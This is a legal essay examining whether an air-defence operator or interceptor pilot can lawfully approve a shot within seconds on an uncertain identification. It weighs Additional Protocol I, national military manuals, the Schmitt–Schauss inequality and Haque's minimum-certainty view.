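# Can a human operator lawfully authorise lethal force in seconds on an uncertain identification?

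## The interceptor pilot's problem and the rules that apply to the shot

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may use force. Anyone who decides on an attack must establish that the target is lawful, take precautions to protect civilians, and hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A planned strike on a building usually leaves time for these steps, but air defence often does not. The person at the console or in the cockpit may have a minute or two to decide whether an unidentified aircraft is about to attack. The wrong decision can lead to the loss of a ship or the death of everyone on an airliner. Lawyers disagree about whether someone in that position can still comply with the law.

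### A hundred seconds

In a hypothetical armed conflict, a warship's radar shows an unidentified aircraft 45 km away, closing at 250 metres a second. The operator has until the aircraft comes within 20 km to approve a defensive shot, which leaves 25 km of flight, or 100 seconds. The display reads "hostile, 70%".

The aircraft may be a bomber or an airliner. Its speed doesn't show which, because 250 metres a second is 900 km an hour, an ordinary cruising speed for a passenger jet. The 70% is a confidence score that the classifier attaches to its own output, and it need not equal the chance that the aircraft is hostile. If a radio challenge and the pause for a reply take 20 seconds, they use up a fifth of the operator's time, and the aircraft comes 5 km nearer.

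A pilot sent to intercept the same aircraft faces the same deadline but can also try to identify it by sight. A fighter flying towards it at 300 metres a second from 33 km away meets it after a minute, with 40 seconds left. But the two aircraft close the last 2 km in under four seconds, and at night or in cloud the pilot may see only lights. To read the markings, the pilot must turn and come alongside, which uses up some of the 40 seconds.

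A remote operator approving an interceptor drone works from a camera picture sent over a link that may lag or fail. A slow drone must launch early, so the operator has to approve it sooner, with less information. But if the drone can turn away, the operator can still decide after launch whether to continue the attack.

### Who fires

An operator is *in the loop* when the weapon cannot fire until a person approves the engagement, and *on the loop* when the weapon fires unless a supervising person stops it. If the operator freezes for 100 seconds, the weapon does not fire in the first case but does in the second.

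An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This definition is close to the wording of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces similar definitions through the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a group of government experts at the United Nations. A weapon with a person on the loop fits the definition because it can fire without further action from that person. One such weapon, the Phalanx, is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy put into service in 1980 against incoming threats. It can search, track, fire and assess the result with no operator input during the engagement.

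The warship's weapon in the example is different, since a person approves each shot. The definition in the UN group's draft text of June 2026 excludes systems for which the people carrying out the attack determine the specific target. Sari reports that critics of this approach worry a weapon would fall outside the definition even if a person merely rubber-stamps what the machine proposes. The worry fits the example well, because software has done most of the identifying and the operator may add little beyond a keystroke. Yet the targeting rules apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the operator, because pressing the key is a decision to attack.

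### Whether the rules apply at all

IHL applies only in armed conflict. According to the ICRC's overview of targeting, the first thing to settle about any strike is whether it takes place in one. If the warship is patrolling in peacetime, stricter rules govern the shot, including the conventions that protect civil aviation.

The main written rules on choosing and attacking targets in an armed conflict are in a treaty, *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (ICRC, 1977). Article 49(1) defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". A captain who fires purely to save the ship is therefore still carrying out an attack and is bound by the duties that follow.

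A second scope clause, Article 49(3), causes more trouble. It applies the Protocol's rules on protecting civilians to land, air or sea warfare that may affect civilians on land, and otherwise leaves the law of armed conflict at sea and in the air unchanged. As treaty law, those rules therefore largely do not cover a missile fired from a ship at an aircraft over open water. Article 57(4) partly fills the gap by requiring each party to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Sassòli and Quintin (2014), in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare*, conclude that the detailed precautions do not bind as such in air-to-air fighting, and that the duties there come from other rules of international law, mostly custom.

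The gap is narrower than it looks. According to the ICRC's casebook on air warfare, nobody disputes that the ban on attacking civilians directly applies in the air as it does on land. For the details, lawyers turn to a manual from HPCR (2014), a Harvard research programme whose expert group, including Sassòli, restated the law of air and missile warfare. The manual is not binding, but it includes rules written for aircraft in flight. The Protocol's articles remain the fullest statement of the operator's duties, although over the sea their legal force comes mostly from customary law.

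### The rules in the order the operator meets them

Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction. The parties must always tell combatants apart from civilians, and military objectives apart from civilian objects, and they may attack only the military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Unlike an enemy bomber, which qualifies by its nature, an airliner can qualify only through how it is being used.

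So the "hostile" label on the display may be good evidence of the legal category, but it is not the category itself. IIHL's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022), an expert text on naval warfare, defines the protected category of civil airliner as a clearly marked civil aircraft carrying civilian passengers along air traffic service routes. The ship's operator can compare the track with a known route. Only the pilot has any chance of seeing the markings, and neither can confirm that civilian passengers are aboard.

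An airliner can lose its protection, for example by carrying troops, gathering intelligence or clearly resisting interception. Under HPCR's Rule 60, straying into a no-fly zone is not enough. Even after an airliner loses protection, Rule 68 permits an attack only if diverting the aircraft to land is not feasible, no other means of control exists, the circumstances are grave enough, and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. Under Rule 69, an appropriate level of command ought to make the decision, and the person who has 100 seconds to decide may not be at that level.

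Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a place of worship, a house or a school. If there is doubt whether such an object is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Neither rule defines how much doubt counts.

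The second sentence also fits a radar contact badly. It applies when a commander knows that a building is a school but not whether soldiers are in it, whereas an operator may not know whether the contact was ever civilian. HPCR's Rule 59 has the same limitation. In case of doubt, civilian airliners are presumed not to be contributing to military action, but this helps only once the operator knows that the contact is an airliner. One can close the gap by treating any contact that might be an airliner as normally civilian, or by applying Article 50(1), since there are people on board whose status is in doubt. Both steps are defensible, but the text contains neither. Experts also disagree about which aircraft the presumption covers. The San Remo experts extended it to civil aircraft generally, while the Harvard group limited it to airliners. Sassòli and Quintin find that the group's commentary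 does not explain this restriction.

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military and that the Protocol does not forbid attacking them. As Sari argues from the wording and drafting record, this duty applies to the particular object under attack. A pilot who knows that enemy bombers are lawful targets must therefore still do everything feasible to verify that this contact is one.

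The duty depends on what is "feasible", which several states read as practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian and military. The ICRC counts the urgency of destroying the target among those circumstances, and the British writer A. P. V. Rogers adds the time available for the decision. Having only 100 seconds therefore reduces what the pilot must do, but the pilot must still do what is practically possible in that time.

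What remains of it can be listed. HPCR's Rule 40 calls for the best means available, having regard to the immediacy of the threat, and names the checks that may matter:

- visual identification, and replies to radio warnings;
- infrared, radar and electronic signatures;
- identification modes and codes, the automatic replies by which aircraft declare themselves;
- the number of aircraft and their formation;
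- altitude, speed, track and flight profile;
- air traffic control information about flights expected in the area.

Several of these checks take the operator almost no time because the sensors have already collected the data, such as whether the contact is climbing or descending and whether it is answering on a civil code. Flight plans are also quick to check if someone loaded them before the watch began, but may take longer than 100 seconds to obtain if not. Apart from that, only the radio challenge and a visual check by a fighter take significant time.

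Silence after a challenge is hard to interpret, because an airline crew that doesn't answer may be listening on another frequency. The Canadian military manual, which Sassòli and Quintin quote, lets a force attack a civil aircraft of doubtful status if it fails to clarify its status when called upon. They explain the rule by physical necessity, since only an answer from the crew can remove the doubt. But they also insist that a belligerent who perceives the aircraft to be protected may not attack it, whatever its crew failed to do.

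They also hold that someone who attacks a target without knowing what it is, despite having doubts and being able to check, is deliberately launching an indiscriminate attack. The condition about being able to check is hard to apply to the warship example. Rogers, whose approach they endorse, would call the attack off if verification is too dangerous, if the lack of it puts civilians in real danger, and if friendly forces are not in immediate danger. He was writing about aircrew attacking ground targets, and they can usually fly home. The operator on the warship does not know whether friendly forces are in immediate danger.

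The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian loss "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Compliance depends on what the operator expected, not on what happened. The rule also presupposes that the target is a military objective, which is why Sari places verification before it. If the contact is a bomber, the incidental harm is whatever the missile or the wreckage does to others, such as a fishing boat below. If it is an airliner on an ordinary flight, the shot has struck a civilian object, so the harm to the passengers is not incidental and no military advantage can be weighed against it. The plain text therefore gives the operator no formula for weighing a 30% chance of having the wrong target.

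**Cancelling or suspending.** The last duty continues until impact. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Suppose a ship launches a missile averaging 1,000 metres a second at an approaching aircraft 20 km away, and they meet 16 seconds later. If a civil code appears on the display in that time, and the crew can destroy the missile in flight or steer it away, they must do so. The threshold is higher than in the rule of doubt, because the error has to become apparent. The weapon's design also matters, because the duty has no practical effect after launch if nobody can destroy or divert the missile.

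### What binds a state outside the treaty

Some of the states most active in the air, including the United States, Israel, Turkey and Iran, never joined the Protocol, so the relevant rules for them are customary. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that distinction and proportionality bind the United States as customary law. The case that the duty to verify targets is also customary is nearly as strong. The US Air Force's 1976 pamphlet on the law of war copied Article 57(2)(a)(i) word for word, although the United States prefers the term "practicable" precautions. Sassòli and Quintin regard the duties to verify and to cancel as necessary consequences of the ban on attacking anything but military objectives. By that reasoning, a state that accepts the ban has also accepted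 both duties.

Only the rule of doubt is seriously disputed. The ICRC lists it as customary for both persons and objects. Sassòli and Quintin concluded in 2014 that the presumption that an object of doubtful status is civilian lacked enough support from states, and cited American criticism of it. They added that customary law does not presume such objects to be military either. An attacker in doubt may not assume that the object is military and must find out what they can about it.

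### Three questions behind one percentage

Arguments about the 70% tend to conflate three questions: what the object is, what the operator could still check, and what harm the shot would do. The display helps answer only the first, and only partly, because someone must still determine whether a "hostile" object is a "military objective".

The answers can differ. An operator who sees "hostile, 95%", skips a radio call there was time to make, and destroys a bomber has not done everything feasible, though no civilian died. An operator who makes every call, hears nothing, fires and hits an airliner may have met the duty to verify and still have killed two hundred people. A third may be certain that the target is a bomber but have to hold fire because of what lies underneath it. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, object to looking for one threshold, "certain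 enough", for confirming the target, counting civilian harm and deciding when precautions are due. They are surely right that those tasks need to be kept separate, whatever one thinks of their wider position.

Trumbull's own illustration shows how easily the questions can be confused. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Trumbull imagines a drone that recognises enemy armoured vehicles 99% of the time but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Trumbull proposes flying it at night, keeping it 500 feet from schools, and fitting a smaller munition where civilians may be near. Keeping away from schools makes a mistaken identification less likely, and the smaller munition limits the damage around a correct target. Flying at night means that a bus struck by mistake will probably be empty. That could save many lives, but an empty school bus is still a civilian object and the drone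 has still attacked it. Trumbull treats the night flight as a proportionality measure, which seems a stretch because the bus in this case is the target. None of these measures would help the warship. It cannot choose the time of day, and a smaller warhead would not protect the people inside the aircraft it hits.

### Orders that are stricter than the law

Crews in action work from rules of engagement rather than directly from the Protocol. These orders set out when and how they may use their weapons, and are often stricter than the law. In the 1991 Gulf War, allied aircrew attacking targets in populated areas had orders to bring their bombs back if they lacked positive identification. Positive identification is a military working standard, and the term does not appear in Additional Protocol I. NATO doctrine, as Sari quotes it, defines it by "reasonable certainty" that the entity is a valid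 military objective.

An operator who fires on one sign of hostility when the warship's orders require two independent signs has disobeyed those orders, but has not for that reason alone broken IHL. Nor does following loose orders make an unlawful shot lawful. This difference between orders and law also affects what can be inferred from state practice. States that forbid their pilots to fire without positive identification may believe the law requires it, or may only want to avoid news coverage of civilian deaths. The American military lawyer W. Hays Parks argued that US bombing restrictions in Vietnam went far beyond the law and were political. Sassòli and Quintin answer that the United States never said so at the time, and they count such restraint as evidence of customary law.

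### Four answers

There are four main views on what this means for an operator with 100 seconds. One is that the law requires a reasonable decision, made in good faith on the information available, so a person can make it in seconds and needs no fixed percentage of certainty. Opponents reply that an operator who is still unsure whether the aircraft is civilian must treat it as civilian and hold fire, however short the time. A third view is that commanders do the legal work beforehand, when they set the zones, the warnings and the criteria for firing, and the operator only applies what they decided. The fourth is that if a weapon, or the way a force uses it, leaves no time for the judgement the law requires, the force may not use it in that way.

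## The view that a reasonable decision is enough

The drafters of Additional Protocol I considered requiring certainty and rejected it. In 1973 the ICRC offered two wordings for the duty to verify targets. Under one, planners "shall ensure" that they have identified the objective as military, and under the other they "shall take all reasonable steps" to do so. According to Sari's account of the conference records, the British delegation objected that "shall ensure" would create an absolute and unrealistic obligation, and Belgium argued that precautions are duties of effort, not of result. The conference settled on "everything feasible". A mistaken shot therefore does not by itself breach the duty.

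Schmitt and Schauss, who support this view and have both taught the law of targeting to American and allied forces, argue that "doubt" in the rule of doubt cannot mean any doubt at all, because states have always attacked some targets despite doubt. The delegates who wrote the rule never settled how much doubt forbids an attack.

The drafting record offers limited support for this reading. The conference rejected a proposal by Belgium and Britain that the presumption of civilian status should last only until there were "reasonable grounds for supposing" that a person was about to commit a hostile act. That proposal is close to what the first view now finds in the text. Delegates also debated an exception to the presumption about objects, for troops in contact with the enemy whose security required it, but the final text does not include one.

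The view is most persuasive when holding fire is also dangerous. If the contact in the warship example is a bomber and the operator waits for certainty, sailors may die. An enemy who knew that any doubt ruled out an attack could protect its aircraft by flying them at an airliner's height and speed.

Even the ICRC accepts part of this argument. Its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting requires "the level of certainty that can reasonably be achieved". It lists three factors: the intelligence available, the urgency of the situation, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to the attacking forces or to protected people and objects. All three are present on the warship. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) quotes another part of the passage, in which the ICRC rejects any comparison with the strict standard of criminal trials.

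But the guidance can't mean that the best evidence available is always good enough, because 100 seconds may allow the operator nothing better than a guess. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law avoids that reading by calling for "sufficient indications to warrant an attack".

### The reasonable attacker

Courts and expert groups have mostly based the standard on reasonableness. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. The judges held that nobody may attack a person when it is "not reasonable to believe", given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. In Radovan Karadžić's case in 2019, appeal judges applied a similar test to attacks on objects. The Harvard group's manual on air warfare sets the threshold at the degree of doubt that would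 make "a reasonable attacker in the same or similar circumstances" hold back.

For the warship, that attacker is presumably a trained air defence officer with the same display and the same 100 seconds. The comparison excludes hindsight, since nobody may judge the operator by what divers later find on the seabed. It also excludes an honest but foolish belief. An operator who sincerely thinks that every fast contact is a bomber fails the test. (Whether an honest mistake excuses the operator from punishment is a separate matter.)

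The test is less useful to someone who has to decide. An officer who is told that a reasonable officer would abstain when doubt becomes too great still doesn't know how much doubt is too much. Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, makes the test more specific by describing how a reasonable person treats evidence. Decision-makers should weigh the quality of the sources, the remaining uncertainties and other possible explanations, and ask how certain the analyst is and why. The operator cannot do much of that in 100 seconds, but a reasonable operator would know before the watch began what "hostile, 70%" means on that display and how often it has been wrong.

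### What states ask of their own forces

States' written standards differ in wording, and Sari collects several from military manuals. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol is more cautious than any of these, requiring attackers to call for more information even when they have only slight doubt. Critics, including Schmitt and Widmar (2014) in *On Target*, find this unrealistic because slight doubt almost always remains where fighters hide among civilians.

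France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The Spanish manual describes a commander who starts in doubt, which calls for further information, and reaches *certeza razonable* based on the information available at the time. Norway permits an attack only if it is "more likely than not" that the target is lawful. The United Kingdom gives a person the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt". The United States asks for an honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation.

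If the 70% on the warship's display really were the chance that the aircraft is a lawful target, Norway's test would allow the shot. The French and Spanish tests probably would not, since people would not ordinarily call a 30% chance of error reasonable certainty. Read in ordinary English, the British formula is also stricter than Norway's, although it sounds permissive, because a 30% chance that the aircraft is full of civilians is a substantial doubt.

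Britain qualified its formula, though. The ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* reproduces Britain's 1998 statement on Article 50, the article on persons. Under the statement, the rule applies only when substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the information, and it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or "to preserve his military situation". France made a similar reservation.

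The British statement ends with the phrase "in conformity with other provisions of the Protocol", which Schmitt and Schauss's quotation from the later British manual does not include. Without that phrase, the wording might let a captain fire on a doubtful contact whenever the ship was at risk. The other provisions include the ban on attacking civilians and the duty to verify, so the captain may weigh the crew's safety but must still make the feasible checks and cannot attack an aircraft known to be civilian.

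Until 2023, the Pentagon held in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. That year it reversed its position, and decision-makers must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Schmitt, who had pressed for the change since 2016, welcomed it in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War. The revision removes much of the disagreement between Washington and its allies over whether the presumption exists.

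The manual allows an attack despite "some doubt" if decision-makers act in good faith on the information they have, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other duties to reduce the risk to civilians. It lists circumstances that affect what is reasonable, including the time available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. The Department of Defense announced that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. No other state in Sari's list endorses the first view so fully.

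The variation in these states' standards suggests that customary law sets no fixed percentage of certainty. If it did, the standards would presumably reflect it. The variation lends less support to the claim that a very valuable target can justify a shot on weak evidence. Only the American manual expressly lists the expected advantage as a factor, and it still requires the information to indicate a military objective.

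### Why stricter orders do not settle the matter

Schmitt and Schauss conclude that the wide use of the term "positive identification" does not show that states think the law requires any particular level of certainty. Opponents might cite the term because it sounds like a demand for near-proof, but the US military adopted it for ground combat at the start of its operations in Afghanistan and Iraq with the same test of "reasonable certainty" that NATO uses. Schmitt and Schauss regard the label as unfortunate because "positive" suggests one fixed level of certainty, while the level the law requires varies with the circumstances. Commanders also use the term in rules of engagement to impose limits that go beyond the law for policy reasons.

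Their conclusion also weakens part of the evidence on national standards, because the French manual uses "reasonable certainty" to define positive identification. Positive identification procedures can also be too lax as well as too strict. Sari cites the researcher Merel Ekelhof, who warns that forces may formally establish positive identification through a single intelligence source that does not show whether the object is a lawful target.

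The American rule of "near certainty" is a clearer example of policy. In 2013 the White House's *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force* set conditions for counterterrorism strikes outside the United States and outside areas of active hostilities. Officials needed near certainty that the terrorist was present and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. The document separates whether a strike is lawful from whether to carry it out "as a matter of policy", and it lets the president depart from the standards in extraordinary circumstances if the action is lawful. PBS reported that a White House spokesman said in 2016 that the protections exceeded what the law requires.

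Later presidents have treated the rules the same way. Donald Trump's first administration replaced Barack Obama's rules but kept the requirement of near certainty that there would be no civilian casualties, according to Just Security, an online forum on national security law. Joe Biden's version required near certainty about both the target and civilians, and Just Security noted that the president could override it without the public knowing. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, signed a directive in February 2025 that loosened the Biden-era limits. Relaxing these rules by directive did not change customary law.

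The argument over American bombing restrictions in Vietnam depended partly on whether Washington had called them policy at the time. Washington did call the near-certainty rule policy in 2013. The rule was also designed for strikes that officials could usually delay, whereas the crew of a ship that may be under attack cannot wait. It shows how much certainty a state can insist on when it has time, but it is little evidence of what the law requires when someone has 100 seconds to decide.

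### An inequality for doubtful targets

If there is no fixed threshold, something else has to separate a permissible shot from an impermissible one. Schmitt and Schauss propose a comparison. The more valuable the target, the more uncertainty the attacker may accept, and the worse a mistake would be, the less. They write it as an inequality, and an attack on a doubtful target is lawful when

VDE × PDE > VUH × PUH

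The value of the desired effect (VDE) is how much the attack would help the attacker's operations. It depends on the situation, not the type of target. Forces in disorderly retreat are usually worth less as a target than forces that are attacking. For the warship, the desired effect is to stop an air attack, and its value would fall if the aircraft turned away.

PDE is the probability of achieving that effect, and it has three parts:

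PDE = PTI × PKD × NKD

PTI is the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly. Schmitt and Schauss use the example of an insurgent commander who may be in a building. Live video of the commander going in gives a higher PTI than an informant's report from several days ago. PKD is the probability that the attack kills or damages the target as intended. In their example, it depends on the weapon, the building materials and where the commander is standing. NKD is the strength of the link between the kill and the desired effect. It is low if the insurgents can quickly find a capable new leader, because the commander's death may then do little lasting damage. On the warship, NKD is high if destroying the aircraft ends the threat and lower if the aircraft has already released its missile.

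On the other side of the inequality, VUH is the value placed on the harm to civilians or civilian objects if the identification is wrong. PUH is the probability of that harm:

PUH = PTM × PKD

PTM is the probability that the supposed military target is really a protected person or object. Schmitt and Schauss call it the reverse side of PTI, so if the contact can only be a bomber or an airliner, PTM is 1 minus PTI. If the contact might also belong to the ship's own side, PTM is smaller than that, because the inequality includes only harm to persons and objects protected by IHL.

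This calculation assumes that the warship's 70% is an actual probability of correct identification, that the missile has a 0.9 chance of destroying whatever it is fired at, and that destroying a bomber would fully achieve the desired effect, so NKD is 1. The chance of achieving the effect is then 0.7 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.63, and the chance of destroying an airliner is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The shot passes if 0.63 × VDE is greater than 0.27 × VUH, which means the harm from a mistake must be valued at less than 2.33 times the benefit (0.63 ÷ 0.27).

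If the chance of correct identification is 0.3, the shot has a 0.27 chance of stopping an attack and a 0.63 chance of destroying an airliner. It can still pass the test if the harm from a mistake is valued at less than 0.43 times the benefit of stopping an attack.

The missile's reliability has no effect on either limit, because the same 0.9 appears on both sides and cancels out. What remains is the odds that the identification is right:

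| Chance that the identification is right | Chance of the desired effect | Chance of destroying an airliner | Harm must be worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.43 times the benefit |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 times the benefit |
| 70% | 0.63 | 0.27 | 2.33 times the benefit |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 9 times the benefit |
| 99% | 0.891 | 0.009 | 99 times the benefit |

The table can also be used to compare the national standards. Norway's "more likely than not" matches the inequality when the harm from a mistake equals the benefit. A state that insists on 90% is acting as if the harm were nine times the benefit.

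The cancellation fails if the two aircraft are not equally easy to hit. A bomber can jam the missile's radar or turn away, while an airliner flies straight on. Suppose the missile would destroy a bomber 60% of the time and an airliner 90% of the time. At 70% identification, the probabilities of destroying a bomber and an airliner are then 0.42 and 0.27, and the limit falls from 2.33 to 1.56. A weaker link also lowers the limit. If there is an even chance that the bomber has already released its missile, NKD is 0.5, and the limit is 1.17 when the two aircraft are equally easy to hit.

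Schmitt and Schauss would not want an operator or a court to decide a case with these numbers. They call the inequality a cognitive framework and their thoughts somewhat tentative, and they warn that treating the formulas as mechanical calculations would "badly distort" their intent. They write that nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically, though competent commanders usually have a sense of how much a target matters and how likely the attack is to work. They leave it to the reasonable commander to judge when there is enough certainty.

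### Problems with the inequality

The first difficulty, conceded in that warning, is that the values have no unit. One could try counting lives. If a bomber would kill 200 sailors and the airliner carries 200 passengers, the operator may fire when the contact is more than 50% likely to be hostile. If the ship has 5,000 people aboard and the bomber would kill them all, the same method lets the operator fire on a contact with about a 4% chance of being hostile. Few lawyers would accept that, and Schmitt and Schauss do not propose counting lives. But without a method of this kind, a commander who wants to fire can always value the ship highly enough to satisfy the inequality, and nobody reviewing the decision afterwards could show that the value was wrong.

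Schmitt and Schauss can reply that proportionality also requires commanders to compare military advantage with civilian harm, and that armed forces apply it anyway. They already cite proportionality as a place where the law weighs the two against each other. The reply has some force against the complaint about units, but it is weaker as an argument that the inequality is law. The treaty prescribes this weighing for attacks on military objectives, while Schmitt and Schauss use it to decide whether to treat something as a military objective. The American manual and the ICRC's 2009 guidance both make the consequences of a mistake relevant, so the idea has serious support, but neither lays down this formula.

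The result at 30% seems to me the most serious problem. The operator thinks the aircraft is probably an airliner, and the shot has a 63% chance of destroying it, yet the inequality allows the shot if the ship is valuable enough. Schmitt and Schauss accept that a highly valuable attack may be merited despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification". They also accept that mere speculation is never enough, but that limit does not exclude a well-founded estimate of 30%.

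The reasonableness tests seem to exclude firing on a 30% chance that the aircraft is hostile. The judges in Galić's case asked whether it was reasonable to believe that the target was a combatant, but this operator believes that the aircraft probably isn't hostile and wants to fire because the stakes are high. Norway's test forbids the shot outright. The American presumption also seems to exclude it, since information that makes an airliner the more likely explanation can hardly "indicate" a military objective. The first view would be easier to defend if it allowed the stakes to raise the required certainty but never to lower it below a reasonable belief. The legal philosopher Adil Haque includes a minimum of that kind, and the military lawyer Geoffrey Corn varies the required evidence with the type of target and the setting.

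The inequality is more plausible above that minimum. An operator can reasonably believe that the aircraft is hostile at 70%, if the figure is sound. It then makes sense to compare the harm of a mistaken attack with the harm of holding fire, though reasonable officers might still disagree about the answer.

The inequality also has no term for waiting, even though urgency is what makes the first view attractive. The result is the same at 45 km as at 20 km if the display still reads 70%. In effect, the inequality compares firing now with never firing. At 45 km the operator could also spend 20 seconds on a radio challenge and fire later if the aircraft still appears hostile. Stopping a bomber is then no reason to fire at once, since a later shot would probably stop it too.

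The gap is less damaging if the inequality applies only to the doubt that remains after the feasible checks. Schmitt and Schauss treat precautions separately, and Schmitt, writing in Articles of War, limits the weighing to target verification. The American manual also requires an attacker in doubt to take feasible steps to verify the target before attacking. So an operator at 45 km whose figures satisfy the inequality must still make the radio call. At 20 km, with no reply and no time for another check, the operator can rely on the first view's best argument if the evidence supports a reasonable belief that the aircraft is hostile.

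## The view that doubt forbids the shot

An operator who makes the radio call, hears nothing and runs out of time at 20 km may have done everything feasible to verify the target. On the view that doubt forbids the shot, that is not enough to make firing lawful. The word "feasible" appears in the duty to verify targets, in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, but not in the rule of doubt, in Articles 50 and 52. A shortage of time excuses the checks the operator could not make, but it is not evidence of what the aircraft is. In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, the legal philosopher Adil Haque describes attackers as first verifying what they can, then applying the rule of doubt to any doubt that remains.

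The most defensible version of this view allows some doubt but sets a minimum level of certainty that neither urgency nor the target's value can lower. An operator who cannot reach that minimum must hold fire.

### What the drafters left out

When delegates debated the presumption about persons in 1974, some wanted to keep the ICRC's draft so that unscrupulous belligerents could not deny civilians their protection, while others wanted wording that a soldier could understand more easily. Australia proposed that a person of doubtful status should count as a civilian until someone established otherwise. Belgium and Britain proposed a test of "reasonable grounds" that would have protected only a person "who appears to be a civilian". Schmitt and Schauss recount that the delegates rejected both proposals. The adopted text covers anyone whose status is in doubt, regardless of appearance. That breadth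 matters for people on an aircraft that the operator sees only as a radar track.

The delegates changed one word of the ICRC's draft, replacing "presumed" with "considered" to avoid a clash with a presumption about prisoners of war in the Third Geneva Convention. Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf, who took part in the conference and later wrote a commentary on the Protocol, thought the change did not affect the meaning. On their reading, the rule requires attackers to act honestly on the information they have and not on speculation. That is also a minimum standard, but it is much lower than the one needed to conclude that doubt forbids the shot.

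Sweden, joined by Romania, proposed a presumption that would have covered any object of doubtful status. It would have applied directly to the warship's contact. The final text is narrower and does not cover an unidentified aircraft.

The missing exception for troops in contact with the enemy supports the strict view more. Supporters of the exception had argued that the presumption put soldiers at risk and that armies would not respect it otherwise. The drafters allowed for "imperative military necessity" elsewhere in the Protocol, for instance where a state destroys food supplies in its own territory to slow an invader, but Articles 50 and 52 contain nothing similar. Britain and France would have had less reason to add their reservations about protecting troops if the text already contained that limit, although states also make such declarations to record what they think a text means.

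At sea, the strict view has to rely on custom because delegates voted in 1974, by 35 to 33, to keep the words "on land" in the clause that sets the scope of these rules. Some delegates who wanted the words argued that other bodies of law already covered attacks on merchant ships and civil aircraft, so the vote doesn't show that they thought airline passengers deserved less protection than civilians on land.

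Taken together, the record supports the claim that urgency creates no exception better than it supports any particular degree of doubt.

### Slight doubt

The ICRC's 1987 commentary seems to give the strictest answer, requiring attackers with even slight doubt to call for more information. A ban on firing while in doubt would be unworkable, however, and Schmitt, writing in Articles of War, finds no sign in the drafting record that the drafters intended one.

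But the commentary requires seeking more information, and slight doubt is a good reason to do that. The operator has time for a radio challenge at 45 km, but at 20 km there is no time to ask anyone, so the requirement does not settle whether the operator may fire. The ICRC's commentary on Article 50 comes closer to an answer. It recommends considering people of doubtful status to be civilians "until further information is available", but it does not define how doubtful their status has to be.

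A few authorities hold that any doubt forbids an attack. The Netherlands gives a person the benefit of "any uncertainty" until there is proof to the contrary. Just Security places Spain in the same group, along with the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which tried crimes from that country's civil war. Spain's place there is doubtful because its manual requires reasonable certainty, which allows some doubt. A rule against any doubt, applied literally on the warship, would forbid firing even at 99% certainty and would protect almost every aircraft that had not yet attacked.

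The ICRC's later work does not support such a rule either. Haque reads its position as a sliding scale. Any doubt may be enough to forbid an attack when the target has little military value and a mistake would harm many civilians, but only grave doubt is enough when the target is very valuable and the possible civilian harm is very low. A defender of a fixed minimum therefore needs an argument that does not depend on the phrase "slight doubt".

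### Haque's minimum

In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) argues against what he calls the Balancing Approach, in which the required certainty varies with military and humanitarian considerations. He objects that in many situations it would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. The inequality that Schmitt and Schauss proposed in 2019 is open to the same objection.

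Haque's alternative starts by prohibiting soldiers from intentionally killing anyone they believe to be a civilian, or anyone they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant. An operator with no settled belief about whether an aircraft is civilian or military must therefore hold fire, just like one who thinks it is an airliner.

Schmitt and Schauss draw on Haque's 2017 book, which raised the threshold slightly, to set out when it is reasonable to believe that a person is a lawful target. The evidence for that belief must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected. It must also be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming a belief instead of suspending judgement.

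The requirement of weight is easy to miss when the evidence is given as a percentage. Suppose one display reads "hostile, 70%" after a single radar sweep, and another reads the same after three kinds of sensor have tracked the aircraft steadily for a minute. The balance of evidence is the same, but there is much more evidence behind the second figure. An operator could reasonably suspend judgement on the single sweep. It is a separate question whether a figure drawn only from statistics can ever justify a belief about one particular aircraft. Voss warns that people who do not know the weaknesses of intelligence analysis may give vague material more weight than it deserves, and a bare percentage makes that mistake easy to make.

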